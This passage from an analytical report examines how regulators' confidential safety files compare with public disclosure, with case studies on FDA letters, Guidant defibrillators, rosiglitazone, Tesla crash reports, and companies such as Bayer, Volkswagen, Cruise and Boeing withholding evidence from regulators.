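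FDA staff later found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the agency refuses to begin a review because an application is too deficient. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) examined 103 of these refusals. Companies had disclosed only 16 of them, and only 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons. About 85% of the 644 reasons concerned scientific deficiencies.

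Because FDA had refused these drugs, the omissions did not lead doctors to prescribe them, but they could mislead investors, as well as patients deciding whether to join another trial of the same drug. When FDA began publishing the letters, it argued that secrecy had led companies to repeat one another's mistakes, RAPS reported. Refusals are common, and the consultancy Avalere Health found that 37% of the drugs and biological products in FDA's 2018–2022 funding cycle received one.

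### FDA's release of the letters

FDA now cites Lurie's study as a reason to publish the letters. Its *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) points out that sponsors left out 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns, and warns that such omissions may mislead patients and investors. In 2010, an agency task force proposed publishing the letters, but FDA did not act, according to Life Science Leader.

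FDA's 2025 releases began with about 200 letters in July. In September, the agency added 89 letters on applications that were still pending or that the sponsor had withdrawn. The second batch was a larger change because FDA had previously published these letters only for drugs it later approved.

The apparent halt in publication that Liu reported on 12 November 2026 did not last. Hobbs (2026) reports in *Watchdog Wednesday* that by 2 December FDA had posted a letter of 13 November to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug and one from a week later to Capricor Therapeutics about a treatment for muscular dystrophy. Summit had told investors that FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in survival, and had stressed that no approved treatment for these patients had shown one. Hobbs advises companies to write their announcements assuming that investors will soon see the letter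 too.

At least one company, Disc Medicine, went further and published its own refusal letter alongside its announcement in February 2026, according to *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* in BioSpace. One example cannot show that announcements have become more complete. Lurie's team needed inside access to compare announcements with letters, but outsiders can now repeat the comparison with the newer letters. If they found that sponsors still left out about 85% of the safety and efficacy concerns, publishing the letters would have given readers a better source without making companies more candid.

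The policy still lacks a secure legal basis. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that releasing letters about unapproved drugs breaks FDA's own regulations and the law on how agencies make decisions, RAPS reported. The company behind the April petition wants sponsors to have more say before a letter goes online. Marty Makary, who launched the policy as head of FDA and has since left, asked Congress in April 2026 to authorise the releases explicitly, according to Fierce Biotech. FDA planned to propose a rule in October 2026 giving its commissioner wider discretion to publish, though RAPS cautioned that agencies often miss such dates. Under such a rule, a later commissioner could still decide to stop publishing the letters.

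### What the method cannot see

All these studies treat the regulator's file as complete. Turner and colleagues call FDA's reviews a gold standard because sponsors have to report every relevant trial. If a sponsor breaks that rule, comparing the file with the published record will not reveal it. Suppose a sponsor runs ten trials, conceals three failures from everyone, and files and publishes the other seven. The comparison would find perfect agreement and rate this sponsor as more open than one that filed all ten and published seven. The studies therefore measure how selectively sponsors publish the trials they disclosed to the regulator, and a good score doesn't show whether they disclosed every trial.

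They also cover only part of most files. FDA's published reviews describe sponsors' pre-approval trials of drugs that were later approved. The 2022 comparison did not look at trials run after approval, when rarer harms tend to emerge. It also did not test whether the articles reported harms honestly, although Turner and colleagues mention earlier work in which articles on the older antidepressants often gave incomplete accounts of serious adverse events that conflicted with FDA's information.

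Comparing regulators' files with the published record can show who received a distorted picture and how large the distortion was. The likely harm has to be inferred from the decisions those people make, because no file comparison measures injury to patients. Measuring injury requires evidence about what happened to people who used a particular product, as with the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

The FDA had the unsuccessful antidepressant trials and still found enough evidence that each drug worked, so the distortion in the published record does not necessarily mean that the agency was wrong to approve them. But approval only allows a drug to be sold for a given use. Doctors still have to weigh its benefit against its side effects and against other treatments, and they use the published figures to do so.

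The error for any one patient is modest. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.41 means that a randomly chosen patient on the drug would do better than one on placebo about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a drug that does nothing. At 0.31, it is about 59%. The difference would rarely change a treatment decision for patients with severe illness and few alternatives, but it could for someone with milder symptoms who is worried about side effects or could have psychotherapy instead.

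Payers and guideline writers make the same error for many patients at once. An insurer that judged antidepressants by benefit per dollar would have overestimated that benefit by about a third. Guideline writers also compare drugs with one another, so differences in exaggeration between drugs mislead them more than the average exaggeration does. If two drugs each had an effect size of 0.50 in the journals, but the first was exaggerated as much as controlled-release paroxetine and the second as much as mirtazapine, their effect sizes in FDA's data would be about 0.45 and 0.31. A guideline based on the journals might treat them as equally effective and recommend the weaker one because it was cheaper.

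## Cases in which the regulator knew and the public did not

The gap between the FDA's files and the journals made antidepressants look somewhat better than they were. In the four cases below, the regulator had evidence on file of a more specific danger: a heart device that could fail, a surgical tool that often malfunctioned, a drug that might cause heart attacks, and driving software that was in use during fatal crashes.

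Keeping safety evidence from the public can do harm in three ways. People who use the product cannot avoid a danger they do not know about. Nobody outside the agency can see how long it takes to act. Outside analysts cannot catch what the agency overlooks. A short public warning would deal with the first harm, and publishing the date on which the agency received the evidence would deal with the second, but dealing with the third requires releasing the data.

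### Guidant's defibrillators

An implantable defibrillator is a device in the chest that shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. Some units of Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR model short-circuited when they should have delivered the shock, and no test could predict which units would fail. Guidant developed an improved version in 2002 but kept selling older units. Meier (2005) reported in The New York Times article *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices* that Guidant did not tell doctors about the flaw until May 2005.

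The FDA required defibrillator makers to report every year how often each model failed and why, and it kept the reports confidential. Guidant's February 2005 report included a 96-page section on its defibrillators. A table on page 60 recorded an "electrical short" in ten Prizm 2 DRs between June 2003 and May 2004.

Doctors received a much shorter report, which estimated that 98.14% of these units would still be working after three and a half years but gave no causes of failure, so they could not have found the defect from that figure. Guidant eventually counted 28 short circuits among 26,000 units, about one in 900, which was a small share of the nearly 2% expected to fail for any reason. But a short circuit was far more dangerous than a battery that ran down early, because it could disable the device just when the patient needed it.

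Joshua Oukrop, a college student in Minnesota, died of cardiac arrest on 14 March 2005 with one of Guidant's flawed heart devices in his chest. The New York Times' *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (2005) reported that the company had received notice of another failure ten days earlier. The newspaper began reporting on the defect in late May. Guidant wrote to doctors on 23 May and reportedly met the FDA the next day, according to Medical Device Daily (2005). On 17 June, at the FDA's urging, it recalled about 29,000 devices of three models (Meier, *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*, 2005). By 13 December, Guidant had linked seven deaths to short circuits in the Prizm and two other models, according to The Gray Sheet's *Guidant Divulges More Detail On CRM Devices, Forms New Advisory Team* (2005). It had also started posting more failure data on its website.

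The public learned about the February filing only because The New York Times asked for Guidant's annual reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA refused at first, saying they contained trade secrets, then released much of the data on appeal that September without giving a specific reason for the change. The agency's policy was to review such reports within 90 days. Daniel Schultz, who ran its device centre, told Meier he was not familiar with the February report and did not know what share of reports met that target. He also thought sorting hundreds of filings a year into releasable and confidential parts would take too many staff.

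The case counts as one in which the regulator knew only from February 2005, when Guidant submitted that report. It came eight months after the period it covered, although Guidant had taken three months in each of the previous three years. Earlier reports had used the vaguer term "electrical overstress". FDAnews reported that court papers unsealed by a Texas judge in 2006 showed Guidant had decided in January 2005 not to alert doctors, and had drafted a warning letter it never sent. Guidant later pleaded guilty to misleading the FDA about its change to the Prizm and to failing to notify the agency of a correction to another model.

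Guidant had filed several reports of individual short circuits in the FDA's public database, but that database received tens of thousands of reports a year. Outsiders did not know the total number of short circuits, which would have shown that these were not isolated accidents.

Robert Hauser, one of Oukrop's doctors, said that publishing the February data might have saved Oukrop, because his doctors would have replaced the device. This is possible but unlikely given the timing. Somebody would have had about a month to notice one table in a long document, recognise its importance and alert Oukrop's doctors in time for an operation. Other doctors might also have left the device in place, because replacing it requires another operation, which has its own risks. FDAnews' *Guidant Notifies Physicians Regarding Implantable Defibrillator* reported that Guidant advised against early replacement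 even after it disclosed the flaw.

New patients had an easier choice because they could have received a different device at no extra risk. A warning in 2002 or 2003, when Guidant had the evidence and the FDA did not yet have the count, would therefore have done more good than publishing the 2005 report promptly.

### Malfunction reports in a hidden database

Guidant's reports appeared in MAUDE, a public database that doctors and researchers use to look for dangerous devices. From about 2000, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send reports of injuries and malfunctions to an internal database instead. The programme covered about 100 types of device. Manufacturers still had to report deaths in MAUDE.

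The programme became widely known in March 2019, when Kaiser Health News published *Hidden Harm*, an investigation that found at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. An FDA official told Kaiser Health News that the programme was for problems the agency already knew well. A regulator learns little from the thousandth report of a familiar fault, but surgeons using the device may not know about the fault.

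Surgical staplers show how much more the regulator could know than the public. They cut and seal tissue or blood vessels in one movement, so a failed staple line can cause severe bleeding or infection. Kaiser Health News found that in 2016 the FDA posted fewer than 100 stapler injuries in MAUDE, its public database, and accepted nearly 10,000 stapler reports into its internal one. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the internal reports also covered malfunctions that may have injured nobody. The split was more even between 2011 and 2018, when over 56,000 of the more than 110,000 reported injuries and malfunctions were hidden from the public, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public*.

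Douglas Kwazneski, a Florida surgeon, surveyed leading surgeons about stapler malfunctions and found that more than two-thirds had experienced one or knew a colleague who had. He told Kaiser Health News that he had not known the makers were exempt from public reporting. MassDevice reported that Robert Califf, who had run the FDA, had never heard of the exemption programme either, so an agency can hold millions of reports without its own leaders knowing where they are.

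The FDA declined to give reporters a full list of the exempt devices. People could request reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but a surgeon who did not know about the programme had no reason to ask. When researchers called for general release of the reports, Scott Gottlieb, then the commissioner, said he had no immediate plans for it, according to Kaiser Health News. But the agency soon ended the programme and published the whole database, which contained 5.7 million incidents (Lupkin, 2019, *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*).

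Earlier publication would probably have helped surgeons prepare. A surgeon who knew that staplers often misfired could have checked each staple line more carefully and kept a replacement at hand. The reports would have been less useful for choosing between brands, because they do not show how many operations went well. A popular stapler with a low failure rate could generate more reports than a rarely used one with a high rate.

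The stronger evidence is that the FDA had received stapler reports for years but promised a review of stapler safety only after the press coverage. In 2021 it moved internal staplers into a stricter regulatory class. The agency might have tightened the rules eventually without the publicity, but while the reports were hidden, the public could not ask why it hadn't.

### Rosiglitazone and the risk of heart attack

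Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 1999 and the European regulator in 2000, according to *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance*. Diabetes raises the risk of heart disease, so a diabetes drug that also raised that risk could undo much of its own benefit.

In August 2006, GlaxoSmithKline gave the FDA a pooled analysis of its trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia). Heart problems caused by poor blood flow were about 30% more common in patients taking the drug than in the comparison groups. The FDA did not issue a public warning until 21 May 2007, the same day the New England Journal of Medicine published a separate analysis by Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic.

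Nissen and Wolski could do this work because of a lawsuit about a different drug. New York State had sued GSK over unpublished trials of an antidepressant in children, and the 2004 settlement required the company to post its trial results online (Medical Xpress, 2010). Nissen and Wolski identified 116 possible studies, of which 42 met their criteria, according to *The Blow Up*, a later review of the dispute. Of these 42, 26 had never appeared in a journal.

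The calculated odds ratio for heart attack was 1.43. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean that the drug made no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.03 to 1.98. For death from cardiovascular causes, the ratio was 1.64, with an interval of 0.98 to 2.74, so chance alone could more easily explain that result.

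These ratios correspond to a small absolute risk. About 0.6% of patients in the comparison groups had a heart attack, according to Journal Watch. An odds ratio of 1.43 would raise that to about 0.86%, an increase of two to three heart attacks per 1,000 patients over the length of the trials. A doctor is unlikely to notice this because diabetic patients often have heart attacks anyway, so detecting it requires data on thousands of patients.

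Critics faulted the analysis for excluding trials in which nobody had a heart attack. The lower end of its main confidence interval was also so close to 1 that modest changes of method could make the result statistically insignificant, as happened in some reanalyses. MDedge reported that Nissen and Wolski had only the summary results of each trial, so they could not take account of when each heart attack occurred. Opening the register had allowed outsiders to raise the alarm, but had not given them the patient records they needed to test the finding properly.

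Managed Healthcare Executive (2007) reported that the FDA, too, described the risk as unclear in mid-2007, though its commissioner told Congress in June that the agency would strengthen the label's heart warnings. In 2010, Nissen and Wolski added trials to their analysis and obtained a lower odds ratio for heart attack, 1.28. They still judged that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Formulary Watch's *Rosiglitazone use increases odds of myocardial infarction, confirmed*. That September, the FDA severely restricted the drug's use and the European regulator suspended it.

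The FDA lifted most of the US restrictions in November 2013, after researchers at Duke University re-examined the records of GSK's RECORD trial and reached results similar to the original ones. The trial, a large study of heart outcomes, had found no overall increase in cardiovascular hospital admissions and deaths, though it could not rule out a modest increase in heart attacks. Critics had distrusted it because doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug.

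The FDA's file was also incomplete. In July 2012, GSK agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges that included failing to report rosiglitazone safety data to the agency between 2001 and 2007. The missing data included two studies that GSK had begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. Regulators of the Boeing 737 MAX and the robotaxi company Cruise also did not receive the full evidence. The FDA is still a fair example of an informed regulator for the nine months from August 2006 to May 2007, because it then had the pooled analysis that pointed to the danger.

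Publishing that analysis in 2006 would almost certainly have changed what doctors prescribed, since prescriptions fell steeply after the warnings of 2007. It would have prevented heart attacks only if the drug causes them. If the 2007 estimate was right, every 100,000 patients who took the drug for the length of a typical trial suffered about 260 extra heart attacks. If the risk was close to zero, earlier publication would have led some patients to give up a useful drug sooner. Either way, the scientific argument would have started nine months earlier, and patients could have decided for themselves how much uncertainty to accept.

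### Tesla's crash reports

The other three gaps have closed, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, still holds accounts of thousands of Tesla crashes that the public cannot read. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which automation was active within 30 seconds of impact. The rule covers driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road, and automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving.

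NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the rule, lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items in a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA treats the rest of the report as public because police and existing crash databases widely release similar information. If a company properly claims confidentiality, the agency withholds the item until its chief counsel rules on the claim, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains.

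Companies have used this option very differently. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), written for the car news site Electrek, compares their driver-assistance reports. The robotaxi rows below are based on Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* (May 2026).

| Type of system | Company | Crash narratives |
|---|---|---|
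| Driver assistance | Tesla | Redacted in 99.9% of reports |
| Driver assistance | GM, Ford, Honda, Toyota | Almost all public |
| Robotaxis | Tesla | Redacted until 2026, then made public |
| Robotaxis | Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility | Public |

Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 so far, so its redactions hide most of the industry's crash narratives from the public. Its large share does not show that its cars are more dangerous, because Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with these systems than anyone else, and its cars automatically transmit detailed data, which lets the company learn of more crashes.

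Reporters can still reconstruct some of what happened by matching the fields that remain visible, such as the city, vehicle and time, with local news of fatal accidents, as Lambert (2026) does in *Tesla's record month*. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, a record, and four were fatal. Lambert reports that the public had not connected any of those four with the software. Matching can show that the system was active in a crash but rarely what it did. For example, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that are redacted.

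#### The court ruling on confidentiality

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld crash data. The Drive reported that Tesla argued disclosure could harm it financially by letting competitors judge how well its hardware and software worked. On 25 March 2026, a federal judge in Washington ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives and version data, according to a summary in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026). But the judge found that NHTSA had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information, or Tesla's data on whether its cars were within their intended operating conditions.

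The judge accepted that NHTSA's practice of routinely granting Tesla's requests had given the company good reason to rely on confidentiality. Tesla had made the same argument to NHTSA, citing the agency's "long history" of keeping such material private. A regulator that approves confidentiality claims without much scrutiny can therefore strengthen the legal case for later claims, which makes secrecy hard to reverse. The practices of other carmakers did not help the newspaper, because the test depends on how each company treats its own information.

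#### What the robotaxi narratives contained

Soon after the ruling, Tesla released the narratives it had withheld from its robotaxi reports. They covered 17 crashes in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026. In seven of them, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In six, the car touched a fixed object or a parked vehicle while the software was driving. In two others, remote human operators drove into a metal fence and a construction barricade. In one of the remaining two, a dog ran into the car's path, and in the other, another driver reversed into the car.

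Most of this evidence was more favorable to Tesla than the crash count alone had suggested. Tesla nevertheless kept this largely reassuring evidence from the public for most of a year, which the simplest disclosure models would not predict. It may have wanted to keep the details from competitors, or it may have routinely redacted every narrative. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the driver-assistance narratives conceal something worse.

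Outsiders could see from the narratives, but not from the count, that remote operators, who are supposed to help when the software gets stuck, had caused crashes themselves. By November 2026, the newsletter writer Motorhead had counted five remote interventions in the latest reports (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can do the same for driver assistance.

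#### What NHTSA did with the full reports

NHTSA can read the redacted narratives and has used that access. In one investigation, the agency is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system, fails to detect when glare or other poor visibility has impaired its cameras and so fails to warn the driver. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. On 18 March 2026, the agency moved to a more advanced stage of investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

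This sequence gives confidential reporting some support, since a confidential report came just before an attempt to fix the fault. But nearly 21 months passed between the crash report and the advanced investigation, a delay outsiders can measure only because NHTSA published its investigation documents. An earlier account of the crash could have helped drivers, who are supposed to take over when the software fails and can recognise poor visibility. Few drivers would have read a federal crash database, but journalists, insurers and safety groups could have passed the warning on.

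Publishing the narratives would not settle whether the software is safer than a human driver. That comparison requires crash rates, which even NHTSA cannot calculate from its crash data because the order does not require companies to report miles driven. Tesla executives have claimed that the software is ten times safer. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged the methods behind such claims and asked why NHTSA allows Tesla to redact its reports (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

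In late 2026, the narratives of driver-assistance crashes were still withheld from the public. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes Tesla's October report on a car that had crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man. The report confirmed that driver assistance had been engaged but redacted the details. Tesla's robotaxi crash narratives remained public, and the database The Machine Record reproduces one from a September crash in Dallas. Tesla was less open about the approval of new vehicles. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked 21 questions about the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, and that the public version of the answers contained no information.

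### What the choice of cases hides

Journalists or academics exposed these cases, and would not have done so if the regulator had dealt with the danger quickly and quietly. The cases therefore cannot show how often confidential reporting fails. Suppose a regulator's confidential files contain evidence of 100 dangers. The regulator deals promptly with 95 and overlooks five, and journalists discover four of those five. The public then hears only about failures, although the regulator handled 95% of the dangers well. If the regulator had overlooked 50 and journalists had still discovered only four, the public would have seen the same four cases.

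Hindsight makes the table on page 60 of Guidant's report look like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about Oukrop's death. A reviewer in February 2005 would have seen it among many other tables of failures, most of which never led to a recall. To judge whether outside readers would have noticed it, researchers would have to give similar reports to readers who did not know the devices' later history.

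For a fairer test, researchers could draw a random sample of confidential safety reports from several years ago, record when the regulator first acted on each danger, and ask outside analysts to read the same reports without knowing what happened next. The analysts' false alarms would matter as much as their discoveries, because a false alarm can lead patients to avoid a useful treatment.

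## Cases in which the regulator was not told

Opening a regulator's files to the public cannot reveal evidence that the company never submitted. In the five cases below, companies withheld material evidence from officials who were deciding whether a product was safe to sell or keep in use. The products were a drug for heart surgery, a group of pesticides, Volkswagen's diesel cars, Cruise's robotaxis and the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing, Cruise and Volkswagen admitted what they had done. Bayer called its silence about the drug study a mistake, and the main pesticide makers deny that they broke any rule. Other examples include chemical data withheld by DuPont, falsified inspection records at nuclear plants and, more recently, some AI incidents.

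### Aprotinin

Surgeons used aprotinin, which Bayer sold as Trasylol, to reduce bleeding during heart bypass operations. The FDA began reviewing its safety in January 2006, after one published study linked it to kidney failure, heart attacks and strokes, and another linked it to poorer kidney function. On 21 September, the agency asked a committee of outside experts whether the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks.

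Bayer had by then commissioned a much larger study. A contractor examined 67,000 hospital records of bypass patients, 30,000 of whom had received Trasylol and 37,000 other products. The preliminary results suggested that Trasylol patients were more likely to die or suffer kidney failure, heart failure or stroke.

Bayer did not mention this study at the meeting. The committee discussed the two published studies, Bayer's worldwide safety review and the FDA's own database of side effects. It then voted, with 18 in favour and one abstention, that the evidence supported the drug's use in bypass patients, as Bayer announced in *FDA Advisory Committee Strongly Endorses Use of Trasylol® in CABG Surgery Patients* (2006).

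Six days later, Bayer told the agency about the study, according to a public advisory from the FDA. Fierce Biotech's *Bayer kept Trasylol safety study hidden from FDA* reports that the scientist leading the research had asked the company to reveal it. Bayer said it had withheld the data because they were preliminary and raised questions about the study's methods, according to The Pharma Letter. But The Scientist reported that Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard, pointed out that neither Bayer nor its contractor had even acknowledged the study's existence before the meeting. Bayer could have told the committee about the study and its doubts about it, and the committee could then have postponed its vote.

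The doubts were reasonable because doctors had chosen which patients received Trasylol, and those patients may have been sicker to begin with. The FDA made the same point when it advised doctors to consider using the drug only where reducing blood loss was essential. It had given similar advice in February, so the six-day delay probably did little harm to patients. The delay would have mattered much more if the scientist had kept quiet, because doctors would have continued to rely on a nearly unanimous vote by experts who had not seen the largest study.

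The vote might have been the same anyway. In September 2007, two FDA committees considered the observational studies and still recommended keeping Trasylol on sale with a revised label, according to a Bayer release carried by BioSpace. Bayer suspended sales two months later, after a randomized Canadian trial pointed to more deaths with the drug.

### Pesticides

An applicant for European Union approval of a pesticide must submit every safety study it has conducted or justify leaving one out. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén of Stockholm University discovered that EU authorities had never received a 2001 study of one form of the weedkiller glyphosate. The study had found changes in the activity of young rats. Mie and Rudén described the case in *What you don't know can still hurt you* (2022), then checked whether there were others.

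Their follow-up covered tests for developmental neurotoxicity, meaning harm to the developing brain. In such a test, a laboratory gives rats a daily dose of the pesticide during pregnancy and nursing, then examines their offspring's brains, movement, startle response, learning and memory. EU rules don't require this test for every pesticide, but a company that has run one must disclose it.

In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, Mie and Rudén (2023) listed studies that companies had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and looked for each one in the latest EU dossier. They excluded pilot studies and any pesticide without an available EU dossier. Of the remaining 35 studies, nine (26%) were missing from the dossiers. They found no justification for any of the omissions. They then examined what had changed,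 or might change, once EU authorities had the missing studies.

| Effect on EU regulation | Studies | Pesticides |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed to a decision | 3 | Abamectin, ethoprophos, pymetrozine |
| Could change a safety limit or hazard label | 4 | Fenamidone, fluazinam, glyphosate-trimesium, pyridaben |
| None | 1 | Fenamiphos |
| Unknown | 1 | Buprofezin |

The clearest case is abamectin, an insecticide that Syngenta tested in 2005 and again in 2007. EU authorities received the results only after Austria, which was leading the evaluation, asked for them between 2016 and 2018. The authorities then lowered the limits for safe consumption because the offspring of exposed rats had matured late. Some uses, such as spraying apples, could expose people to more than the new limits allowed, so regulators planned to restrict or end them. In April 2023, Sweden withdrew its approval of an abamectin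 product that had been on sale there since 2005.

Ethoprophos, an insecticide, is only partly a case of a regulator not being told, because EU officials had already seen the study that was later omitted. They evaluated the study, by Bayer, in 2005 and reported no effects on the pups' behaviour, whereas a review for the EPA that year found abnormal activity in male pups at every dose. The EU approved the product in 2007. AMVAC later took over the product and applied for renewal in 2016. Its dossier summarised seven of Bayer's other studies on reproduction and development but omitted this one. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) noticed the omission and corrected the earlier EU reading by adopting the EPA's. In 2019 the study contributed to the EU's refusal to renew the approval.

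Thirty-five studies are a small sample, so even if they were a random draw from a much larger set, the true share of missing studies could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 42%. Mie and Rudén don't know whether companies withheld other kinds of test as often. They also could not tell who had failed to pass on a study when the applicant was not the company that had paid for it.

Bayer and Syngenta each sponsored three of the missing studies, and both deny wrongdoing. In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, Bayer argues that two of its studies were finished only after it had applied for EU approval, that it told the authorities the third existed, and that none of them would have changed the assessment. A Syngenta executive told a European Parliament hearing in July 2023 that the company had judged its studies neither mandatory nor informative, according to VAN's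 *'Outrageous': MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023), a reprint of a Guardian report.

At the same hearing, the European Commission's Claire Bury called the omissions a breach of the companies' legal obligations. But she said none of the studies would have been a "decisive factor" in regulatory decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the case of abamectin, whose new limits are based on the withheld studies, unless she meant only the decision to allow or ban a substance.

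Some evidence also weighs against letting companies judge whether a study is informative. Mie and Rudén could compare the testing laboratory's conclusions with a regulator's for six of the nine studies. In four of them, the regulator found that harm began at a lower dose than the laboratory had concluded.

Nobody has shown that a withheld study led to a particular child's injury, but people were exposed while the authorities lacked the evidence. A summer survey of playgrounds near orchards and vineyards found fluazinam, a fungicide that apple growers in northern Italy use heavily, on grass at 12 of 24 sites. The fungicide's sponsor had a 2005 study that could have helped officials decide whether such exposure was safe for children's brains. A finding that it was safe would also have helped the families living there.

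### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit for nitrogen oxides in official tests but emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company had installed illegal software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that about 482,000 cars sold since 2008 were affected.

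The EPA and California's air regulator received test results that were accurate for laboratory conditions but badly misleading about how the cars performed on the road. Neither later testing of cars already in use nor the EPA's own sampling, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, indicated a problem.

Road tests by outsiders led to the discovery of the software Volkswagen used to fool EPA pollution tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesel models in real driving conditions, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20 (WVU Today, 2015). The regulators investigated and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that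 the cars contained the software (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

Nitrogen oxides help form smog and fine particles, which can trigger asthma attacks and other illness. A car that emits 20 times the limit pollutes as much as 20 cars that just meet it. Most of the people who breathed this pollution had not bought the cars and could do little to avoid it, so a public warning would have protected them much less than it would protect a patient choosing a heart device. They depended on the regulator, which had approved the cars based on the tests.

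### Cruise's robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Prosecutors told Local News Matters (2024) that the car then failed to detect her underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her more than 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

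Cruise submitted two reports to NHTSA that left out what happened after the impact, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. The reports therefore described only a collision that another driver had caused and that might have been hard to avoid. They omitted a serious failure by Cruise's software, which had set off again with a person under the car.

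California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise responded that it had shared the video promptly. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company then stopped driverless operations nationwide. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

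In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, file regular reports and meet the agency every quarter. That November, it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that prosecutors cited Cruise's internal investigation and its offer to cooperate.

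The woman had already been injured before the false report, but the report put other people at risk because Cruise's cars kept driving in San Francisco for three weeks while regulators pieced together what the software had done. A similar crash was unlikely in that time, but the regulators could not weigh the risk without knowing it existed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Pilots who did not understand MCAS could end up trying to raise the nose while the software pushed it down.

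Boeing mentioned MCAS, software that could lower the 737 MAX's nose, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could lower the nose. It did not submit certification documents describing the change, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

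Boeing's safety analysis did not treat an MCAS failure as potentially catastrophic, so its engineers let the system rely on a single sensor (AIN, 2020). Congressional investigators found that several Boeing engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about MCAS, and that Boeing never fixed the problems (CBS News, *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*).

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. According to PubKGroup, the FAA officials responsible for pilot training learned during the crash investigations that Boeing had changed MCAS and withheld the change.

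#### What the FAA knew after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, the case also came to resemble those in which the regulator was informed. The FAA did its own analysis of the danger and estimated a risk of 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. Over a billion flight hours, that equals roughly 15 crashes with the average death toll of the two that occurred. In January 2019, the agency also reviewed MCAS in detail for the first time, but it never finalised the report.

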